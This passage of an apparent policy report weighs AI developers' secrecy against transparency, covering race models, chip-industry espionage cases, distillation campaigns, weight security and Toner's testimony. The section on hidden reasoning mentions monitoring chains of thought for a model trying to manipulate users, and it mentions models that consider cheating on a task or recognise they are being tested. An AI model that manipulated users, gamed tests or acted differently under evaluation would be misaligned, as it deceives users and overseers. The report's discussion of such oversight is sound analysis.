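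These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one case for each of its four main predictions, and other cases might have fitted less well. A missile programme can also speed up without becoming less careful.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average since agents became the main field of competition, by Cloutier and colleagues' count, and rivals have repeatedly caught up with the leader. This suggests that a small lead decides little. That could change if the best models greatly speed up AI research, because the company with those models could then pull further ahead. Epoch AI expects this effect to grow in the next few years. If a lead did become more decisive, publishing capabilities would be riskier than it is now, according to Emery-Xu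 and colleagues' model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. The risk was higher regardless of what the states knew, partly because each state benefited less from its own caution. This version is closer to commercial AI, where companies that are behind still release their models.

### Sharing methods

Both models are about what rivals know of each other's capabilities, whereas publishing a training method makes rivals more capable. In one pair in the table, A has a capability of 1.8 and B has 0.4. If A published its methods and B's capability rose to 1.6, A's lead would shrink from 1.4 to 0.2. With both capabilities known, the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 80 percent.

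Bostrom makes the same argument without the mathematics. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a finished system safe. If its rivals are less than six months behind, it can't do this work without giving up its lead, and one of them may skip the work. A developer in a close race also can't adopt safety measures that make its system much slower without falling behind. The four-month lag of open-weight models would be too short for Bostrom's six months of work, and the leading closed developers are probably closer to each other than that. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, likewise found that a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, unless it is capable and the rivalry is intense.

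Openness can also make a race safer. Bostrom suggests that outsiders may be especially useful for safety work, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it is capable. Rivals that expect to share in the benefits also have less reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ at 2 and both teams' capabilities known, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the average risk from 42 to 23 percent, which is lower than the 33 percent for hostile teams that keep their capabilities private. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

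Bostrom therefore judges each kind of information separately. Developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals, as long as this does not reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Publishing research and code is mostly beneficial while very powerful AI is far off, and becomes more dangerous as it gets closer. A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing early and becoming secretive later, but its rivals would then have little reason to believe that it would share the eventual rewards.

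## What does espionage in the chip supply chain put at risk?

Rivals can also catch up by stealing secrets from a developer or its suppliers. Several companies design, manufacture and install the chips that frontier developers use, and they have to share confidential information to do so. Someone who steals from a supplier can therefore get the developer's hardware secrets, and vice versa.

### From chip design to data centre

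A chip designer usually leaves manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Nvidia designs the processors that most AI developers use, while Google designs its own. The leading foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Before a designer can start, the foundry gives it a design kit, which sets out how small and how close together the parts of a circuit can be and how the transistors will behave. An expert could learn a lot from the kit about a process that the foundry has not yet brought into production. The designer later sends the foundry its complete chip design.

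The foundry builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon, in hundreds of steps. Its process recipe gives the materials, gases, temperatures and timing for each step. Equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply the machines, and their engineers help adjust them in the factory. The engineers need to know part of the recipe to do this, and their companies also sell to the foundry's competitors.

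An AI processor needs very fast memory, which sits in stacks beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. They have to know well in advance how it will connect to the processor and how much the processor's designer will buy. Server makers then build the chips into computers, and the AI developer, or a cloud company that rents computing power to it, installs them in a data centre.

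| Companies | Confidential information they exchange | How an outsider could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer and foundry | Chip designs, design kits, yields, order volumes | To copy a circuit or judge how well a new process works |
| Foundry and equipment maker | Parts of the process recipe, experimental results, plans for new machines | To improve a rival process or win equipment orders |
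| Chip designer and memory supplier | Technical specifications, prices, delivery dates | To predict a new product or bid for the same supply |
| Chip seller and data-centre operator | Chip counts, prices, delivery dates, cooling needs | To estimate computing power or bargain for a lower price |
| Data-centre operator and AI developer | Site layouts, network designs, reserved capacity | To plan an intrusion or guess the size of future models |

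The yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work, is among the most sensitive of these numbers because it largely determines what a chip costs:

cost per working chip = price of the wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

Suppose that a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 60 large chips. Each working chip costs about $667 at a yield of 50 percent and about $417 at 80 percent. Anyone who knew the yield could estimate the designer's profit on each chip, and a rival foundry could tell how far behind it was. The foundry's record of how it raised the yield is even more useful to a rival, because it could skip the experiments that failed.

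### The secrets a developer holds for its suppliers

A developer that rents computing power may know little more than the type of chip, the amount and the price. One that orders chips in bulk also learns about delivery dates and future products, because it has to plan data centers and electricity long before the chips arrive. A developer that designs its own chips may also see design kits, yields and plans for memory. Google has designed its own for about a decade, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was developing chips with Broadcom. A partner like Broadcom handles much of the contact with the foundry, so OpenAI may see less of the foundry's information than a company that works with the foundry directly.

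Companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement before they exchange such information. A typical agreement defines which information is confidential, limits its use to the project, restricts which employees may see it, and stays in force for years after the project ends. It often covers prices and volumes, and sometimes the existence of the deal. Suppliers also need these terms to keep their trade secret protection.

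A developer therefore can't publish everything it knows about its own hardware, even if it wants to. If it disclosed what it paid for each chip, the supplier's other customers could demand the same price. Publishing a yield would reveal information about the foundry. The developer may also welcome the restriction, because if it has negotiated a low price, it won't want rivals to ask for the same one.

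But these agreements are a weaker excuse for withholding information the developer produces itself, such as safety test results. They also usually let a company comply with a legal order to disclose, though it must often warn the other party first. Outsiders can rarely check what a developer has promised, because the agreements are themselves confidential, so a company could blame its suppliers for withholding information that it would prefer not to disclose anyway.

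### The US government's request in 2021

Chip makers and the US government clashed over customer confidentiality in September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. The Department of Commerce gave companies 45 days to answer a questionnaire about the supply chain. The department asked chip makers for their stocks, delivery times and backlogs, and for the names of the three largest customers for each product, with each customer's share of sales. Answering was voluntary, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she might compel answers from companies that did not cooperate.

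The question about customers was especially awkward for TSMC, which makes chips for companies that compete with each other. A list of customers and percentages would have shown how much each was buying. TSMC's general counsel publicly promised not to reveal sensitive customer information, and South Korea's government raised its own companies' concerns with the US government.

TSMC answered by the November deadline but withheld data about individual customers, and Samsung and SK Hynix also left customer details out of their replies. The department had offered to keep commercially sensitive answers out of the public record, so the companies were refusing to share this information even in confidence.

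The department still learned a good deal from the more than 150 responses it received. In January 2022 it reported that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. It could calculate this from combined figures without knowing who bought from whom, but such figures would have been much less useful for finding out whether a particular company was hoarding chips.

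### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

Two years later, Chen Li-ming, an employee of TSMC's supplier Tokyo Electron, began collecting TSMC's secrets. He had worked on yields at TSMC before moving to Tokyo Electron's marketing department in Taiwan, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026). He wanted to help Tokyo Electron win orders for the machines that TSMC would use in its most advanced process.

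From August 2023, Chen Li-ming repeatedly asked engineers he knew at TSMC, including Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal files on their work laptops. They met in restaurants and private homes, where he photographed more than ten documents on the screens with his phone, as the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reported in *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026).

Between May 2024 and June 2025, another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unwitting colleague's username and password to log in to a database he had no permission to use. He photographed confidential material and sent it to Chen Li-ming. The stolen information included experimental results and details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. An equipment maker could use the results to adapt its machines to TSMC's needs before a competitor did.

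On 27 April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to 10 years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. The court found that some of the documents contained trade secrets in technologies that Taiwan protects under its National Security Act. Wu and Ko did not appeal. The Supreme Court rejected the other two men's appeals on 30 July, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). A Tokyo Electron employee, Lu Yi-yin, admitted destroying evidence and received a suspended 10-month sentence, according to 謝's *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (2026).

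Chen Li-ming stole TSMC's secrets because he wanted to sell machines to TSMC. He was not trying to help another foundry or, as far as these accounts show, a foreign government. Tokyo Electron legitimately needed some information about TSMC's processes, so TSMC could not protect itself by telling its supplier nothing.

### The alleged plan to use TSMC secrets in China

In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors announced a separate indictment, accusing a former TSMC deputy manager of copying 21 documents about protected technologies for use in China. They are seeking a seven-year sentence. They allege that in 2023 and 2024 the manager conspired with a Hong Kong national to set up CSMAC, a company in China that would analyse semiconductor materials, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026). The alleged partner has since died, and prosecutors did not charge him. TSMC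 discovered the copying in an internal investigation and recovered all the copies.

Prosecutors came across the case while investigating an alleged espionage network linked to the Chinese military, as James (2026) reported in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*. It is the first prosecution of its kind in Taiwan, according to ABC Color's *La Fiscalía taiwanesa acusa a un exdirectivo de TSMC* (2026). The engineers in the Tokyo Electron case had also taken protected technology, but to benefit a Japanese company.

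Reports differ on how many people prosecutors charged. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026) mentions one former executive, and ABC Color, ChinaTechNews.com and James also report one. The journalist Charlene Chen (2026) reports four former employees in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*. The figure of one is better supported because several news organisations reported it independently of Chen's account. The charges are accusations and do not establish that anyone committed a crime.

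### Memory chips

South Korea has had similar cases involving memory chips, which AI processors need in large quantities. In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced a former Samsung department head surnamed Kim to seven years in prison. The court found that Kim had leaked Samsung's process for making 18-nanometre memory chips to ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese competitor. It also sentenced a former employee of one of Samsung's suppliers to two and a half years. Both defendants could appeal.

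The technology was for ordinary computer memory, but manufacturers build the fast memory in AI processors by stacking chips of the same basic type. A competitor that improves its ordinary memory process therefore gets closer to making the fast memory that AI developers need.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former senior engineer at the memory chip maker Nanya. They accuse the engineer of secretly filming confidential information to get a well-paid job in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026).

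### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, involves secrets taken from a frontier developer itself. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its data centres. US prosecutors first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for each category of secrets, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

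Ding began copying text from internal documents in the spring of 2022. He pasted it into a notes application on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

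The secrets described Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds with other companies' processors, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. They also covered the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A rival could have learned from these documents how Google makes its chips work together, which customers can't see by buying access to its models.

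While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

At trial, Ding's lawyer argued that the files were not trade secrets and that Ding had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*). The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

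On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of all seven espionage counts. Unlike theft of trade secrets, economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, as The Next Web explained in *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Chhabria had pointed out at an earlier hearing that Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023, while the evidence of plans to work with Chinese state entities came from that autumn. He wrote that the later evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government," as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

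Chhabria upheld Ding's seven theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Before sentencing, the defence argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and asked for three months of home confinement (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined, though reports differ on the amount. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000.

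The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with a start-up programme that had invested in it and three related Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets, as ABC News reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

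The case is good evidence that one employee could take a large amount of hardware information over about a year, but it provides little evidence that the Chinese government obtained Google's secrets or that a competitor built anything with them. A company with Google's chip designs would still need a foundry able to make the chips and a supply of compatible memory.

### What the thieves relied on

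The convicted TSMC engineers and Ding all relied on access to internal systems. Ding's job gave him access to the documents, Chen Li-ming knew people who could open files for him, and Chen Wei-chieh borrowed a password. None of the accounts of these cases describes a thief using a company's published report.

Published reports may still be useful to spies. Reading one is legal, so an indictment would hardly ever list it as a theft. Someone could also use public information to choose a target and leave no trace of having used it. The known cases are those in which a company or the police noticed something, and an outside intruder who used public information more skilfully might have escaped notice.

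These thieves needed little such help, however, because they had worked at the companies they stole from and already knew which documents were valuable and who could open them. An outsider would have to find this out, and some disclosures would make that easier.

### Which disclosures would help a spy?

A total chip count would be of little use to a thief. It would mainly help a competitor, which could use it to estimate how much computing a developer can do:

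compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days if they run at 40 percent of that speed.

A developer's chip count is more sensitive when it includes sites and delivery dates. A thief could learn when and where a shipment will arrive, and a rival could predict when the developer will be able to train a larger model. Both dangers mostly pass once the chips are running, so publishing a total then is much less risky than publishing a delivery schedule beforehand.

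Supplier terms include prices, supplier names and technical specifications. Prices would help other buyers bargain but would not reveal how a chip works. The names of large suppliers are often already public, and it would be hard to hide that Nvidia sells chips to AI developers. The name of a small contractor that maintains a network or adjusts a machine could be more useful to a spy, because its staff may have access to valuable systems and weaker protection than the developer's own employees. Technical specifications would help a rival directly, and they often belong to the supplier.

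Detailed site layouts would help an intruder or a saboteur more than a competitor. An intruder could use a plan showing guard posts, cable routes and network equipment rooms to work out where to go. A data centre's town and approximate electricity supply reveal much less, and outsiders can often learn both from planning documents and satellite images.

A spy would gain little from learning a developer's yearly energy use, its safety policies or most of its test results. A report about a security failure could help an attacker if the developer has not yet fixed the weakness, but a general account published after the fix would be much less useful.

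The transparency index does not ask developers to publish the most valuable secrets in these cases, such as process recipes, experimental results and detailed chip designs. If Google had disclosed in the index how many chips it trained its model on, a rival could have estimated the size of Google's computer, but it would still have needed documents like the ones Ding copied to build a similar one.

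## Would publishing less prevent the theft of AI secrets?

Publishing less would prevent little theft, because thieves have mostly taken AI secrets from inside companies or extracted them through products on sale. A developer's secrets can reach others by six routes:

- Outsiders break into its systems or a supplier's.
- Employees copy files.
- Rivals hire people who know its methods.
- Rivals train their own models on its models' answers, a technique known as distillation.
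- Someone exposes data by accident.
- The company publishes the information itself.

Saying less in public closes only the route of publication, though it may also leave an attacker with more to find out.

### How secrets get out

In April 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers, and took four terabytes of data. Helen Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that much of it could probably help to train advanced models. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Mercor recruits its contractors openly, so its customers would have done little to hide it by refusing to name it as a supplier.

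Secrecy about its methods did not protect OpenAI from theft. In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model, a hacker got into the company's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

Insiders such as Linwei Ding at Google need publications even less, and accidents happen regardless of what a company publishes. In January 2025, security researchers found a way into DeepSeek's databases. That July, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Developers therefore have some reason to ask how carefully a government agency will protect what they give it.

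Publishing a method helps rivals. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper explaining how it had trained it, and other researchers soon reproduced parts of the method in smaller models. DeepSeek could have prevented this by publishing less, but it wasn't theft, because DeepSeek had chosen to share the method.

### Hiring from rivals

Toner told the senators that an algorithmic secret often amounts to a few sentences. People often carry such secrets in their heads from one company to another. Engineers may use their general skills in a new job but not a former employer's trade secrets, and it can be hard to tell the two apart.

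In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. She found that xAI had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI and had only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time.

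xAI amended its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. Asking recruits about past projects is a routine part of hiring, she reasoned, and a different ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). At most, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the federal statute.

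In July xAI gave notice of an appeal. Hours later OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets four days earlier. xAI filed its opening brief in the appeals court on 24 August, arguing that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" for trade secret claims, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

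Lin ruled only on whether xAI's allegations, if true, would make a case against OpenAI, not on what Li had taken. If the case had gone on, xAI would eventually have had to prove that OpenAI used the stolen secrets. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects this to be one of the hardest questions in such suits. Outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model which methods went into it, so a company's secrecy about training protects its own methods and also hides any it has stolen.

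Publishing less does not stop researchers from changing jobs. It may even encourage poaching, because rivals that cannot read about a method have more reason to hire one of the few people who know it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make similar answers more likely. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's work, then train the student to earn higher grades.

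Google researchers developed the original distillation technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Companies now routinely distil their own models, and Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models this way. The student model never receives the teacher's weights, so distillation cannot copy the whole model. It mainly saves a developer the work of producing good training examples.

In February 2026 OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek had used unauthorised distillation to improve its models, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax,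 over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The three companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using tools, according to Anthropic. DeepSeek also collected inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

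In June, Anthropic told two senators that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is about 640,000 conversations a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer might have. A company may therefore notice such a campaign only when it compares many accounts.

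The US government made similar accusations. In April the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios promised to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also doubted that models built this way would be reliable. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

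China's commerce ministry rejected American claims that Moonshot AI distilled American models to build Kimi K3, which came out in July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it argued that the claims had no evidence or legal basis. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none of them. The foreign ministry later called on the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence about Kimi K3, and that some praised its technical innovations.

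There is fairly good evidence that Chinese developers distilled Claude on a large scale. Anthropic gave detailed counts, described the kinds of technical records that linked the accounts to each company, and reported that other companies had seen some of the same actors. But it did not publish the records. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the accusations to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

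It is much less clear how much distillation helped. Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends on it "in significant part". Toner thought the evidence of distillation was strong, but that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She warned against assuming that their advances come only from theft.

Publishing less would not have stopped these campaigns, because the distillers learned from Claude's answers. Public information helped Anthropic identify the distillers. Anthropic matched account records to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that company's public product plans.

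Distillation may not count as theft in law. It breaches the American developers' terms of service, but it is less clear whether answers that any customer can obtain are trade secrets, as a lawyer explains in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Some definitions also depend on who does the copying. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction or direction. The term would not cover an American company that did the same to an American rival.

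### Why developers hide their models' reasoning

The intermediate steps that reasoning models write out are especially valuable for distillation, because a student model can learn from them how to work through a problem. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved an open-weight model's performance in competition mathematics by training it on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Gemini model.

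According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably for fear of distillation. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning by default either. Developers often provide a summary instead.

When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's raw reasoning, but it also cited safety, because it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was trying to manipulate users. If users could read the raw text, OpenAI would feel pressure to train the model to make it presentable, which might make the text less useful for monitoring. This is a good reason not to show raw reasoning to every customer, but a weaker reason to withhold it from safety researchers.

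When users see only a summary of a model's reasoning, they lose a way to check its answers. A programmer, for example, may not find the mistaken assumption that led to a bug. Customers also typically pay for the hidden text. Outside researchers lose evidence about whether a model considered cheating on a task or recognised that it was being tested, so they must study open-weight models or ask the developer for access. The full text would not settle such questions, because models do not always write down what influenced their answers.

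Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder but does not reliably prevent it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt the reasoning they send to customers, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) reports that researchers have recovered readable text from it.

### Five levels of security

A thief who wants a whole model needs its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of security for protecting weights. Each level should stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one below it.

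| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states, in their ordinary operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

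Level 5 includes measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers argues that no single company could afford it. Google said Gemini 2.5 was "aligned with" level 2. Anthropic has admitted gaps in its protection against insiders and states, and did not claim level 5.

Customers and legislators need such a statement more than an intelligence agency does. An agency that reads it learns that it could probably get in, but one with a hundred people to spare can find that out for itself, which customers and legislators usually can't do.

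A limit on outgoing data, such as Anthropic's, protects large files much better than small ones:

time to copy a file = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

Suppose a company limits outgoing data to one gigabyte an hour. Copying out four terabytes of weights would take 4,000 hours, or more than five months, which would give the company time to notice. A 50-kilobyte note describing a new training method would take less than a fifth of a second.

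A company has to limit who knows the contents of a short note to protect it, and watch for employees who might take it. Toner told the senators that state employment law may discourage the intensive vetting and monitoring this requires, and asked Congress to consider removing these barriers. She also warned that measures aimed at immigrants in general would harm American developers, which depend heavily on foreign researchers.

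### Security that does not depend on secrecy

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Enemies tend to learn a design eventually, and an army can change a key much more easily than it can replace all its equipment.

Modern cryptographers follow this principle. The US government chose its main encryption standard, AES, through an open competition in which experts from many countries tried to break the candidates. Anyone can read the design, yet governments use it to protect classified information. Secret designs have often done worse. In 2008, for example, researchers showed that the undisclosed cipher in a widely used transit card was weak.

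Developers can apply the same principle to their security policies. Anthropic could disclose that a second employee must approve some kinds of access, because knowing the rule does not give a thief the second approval. A rule that works only while it is secret gives no protection against employees who know it. Nevo and colleagues published their recommended defences even though attackers could read them.

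The principle also applies to test methods. Outsiders who know how a developer tests its models can find flaws in the tests, much as cryptographers find flaws in a cipher. The developer can still withhold the exact questions so that nobody trains a model on them.

A company need not publish every detail of its defences. Experts can examine a whole cipher, but a developer's defences consist of thousands of programs, machines and people, and nearly always contain an undiscovered weakness. A detailed network map could help an attacker find it before the developer does. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, companies should not rely on secrecy for their security, but secrecy can still be a useful extra obstacle.

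The principle does not apply to the weights, because the defences exist to protect them. A developer can make a stolen key useless by replacing it, but training a new model doesn't stop a thief from using the old one. Algorithmic secrets are similar, since a developer can't take back a method once a rival has learned it.

### Toner's case for disclosure

Toner drew a similar line in her testimony. She wanted American developers to guard their weights, algorithms, datasets and chip designs more closely, but argued that concern about theft "must not be used as an excuse" for withholding information about risk. She listed five kinds of information worth sharing:

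- results of tests of what models can do and what risks they pose
- the goals and rules that developers train their models to follow
- developers' reasons for believing that their safety measures are good enough
- data on how developers use AI internally and how far they have automated their own research
- employees' warnings about risks to the public

Her argument is about national security as well as openness. If officials do not know what the best models can do, they cannot judge how fast the technology is advancing or prepare for its dangers. Companies currently decide what to tell them and when.

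Toner argued that this information overlaps little with the secrets that thieves want. That is largely true of test results and safety rules, but less so of data on automated research, since a rival that learned which research tasks a developer had given to AI could copy the approach. She did not propose publishing everything, and a developer could instead give sensitive test results to the government or let an independent auditor examine them on its premises under a confidentiality agreement.

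She also pointed out that commercially sensitive information is already at risk inside the companies. Sharing it confidentially creates another copy to steal, but the added risk is smaller than the risk to that copy alone. If the two risks are independent:

added risk = risk of theft from the recipient × (1 − risk of theft from the company)

For example, if the chance of theft is 30 percent at the company and 10 percent at a government agency, sharing raises the total risk by 7 percentage points, from 30 to 37 percent. If the company's own risk were 5 percent, sharing with the same agency would add 9.5 points. Toner's argument is therefore strongest for companies with poor security, and a company with excellent security has more reason to ask how an agency will store its information.

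### Findings that are dangerous in anyone's hands

To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers may have to collect answers that would help. A developer should withhold those answers even if they have no commercial value and the developer has no rivals.

Findings about hacking usually become less dangerous once the software maker has fixed the flaw and its customers have installed the fix. Security researchers therefore commonly give the maker a deadline, often 90 days, before they publish. Biological findings rarely become safer on a similar schedule, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can.

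Withholding only the dangerous part of a paper can be hard. In 2011 an American biosecurity board recommended removing key details from two papers on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. Officials struggled to find a practical way to give those details only to the scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publishing both, though it was divided over one of them.

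AI developers can often separate a test result from the dangerous material behind it. A developer could publish how many novices took part in a biology test, how much better they did with the model's help, and how experts scored their work. It could share the questions and answers with government specialists but not the public.

Even the score might show an attacker which model to use. That is a reason to strengthen the model's safeguards before publishing the score, but it does not justify withholding the score permanently.

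## Why do outsiders want operational detail?

Outsiders want operational detail mainly because a frontier model could harm people who have no say in how its developer builds and runs it. The developer would bear only part of that harm, so it may spend too little on prevention. Customers, legislators and neighbours need facts from inside the company to tell whether it is spending enough.

### Who pays for an accident

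A developer that considers only its own losses will pay for a safety measure if the measure costs less than this:

cut in the chance of an accident × total harm × developer's share of the harm

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $200 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the measure saves it only $20 million in expected losses, and it has no financial reason to buy it. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so its share of the harm shrinks as the possible accident grows.

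Disclosure helps only if someone acts on it. Customers can leave a careless developer, insurers can charge it more, and legislators can require safety measures. A developer's leaders may also want to prevent harm for its own sake, but outsiders have to take their word for it.

AI Frontiers adds two reasons why markets provide too little security. Some security work, such as fixing bugs in software that everyone uses, benefits the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave it to the others. Companies also tend to invest in security after a breach, although good security takes a long time to build.

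### Models that never reach customers

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares this to crash tests for cars, which suit products that mainly endanger their users. An AI model can do damage long before release, while the developer's own staff use it to write code or produce training data.

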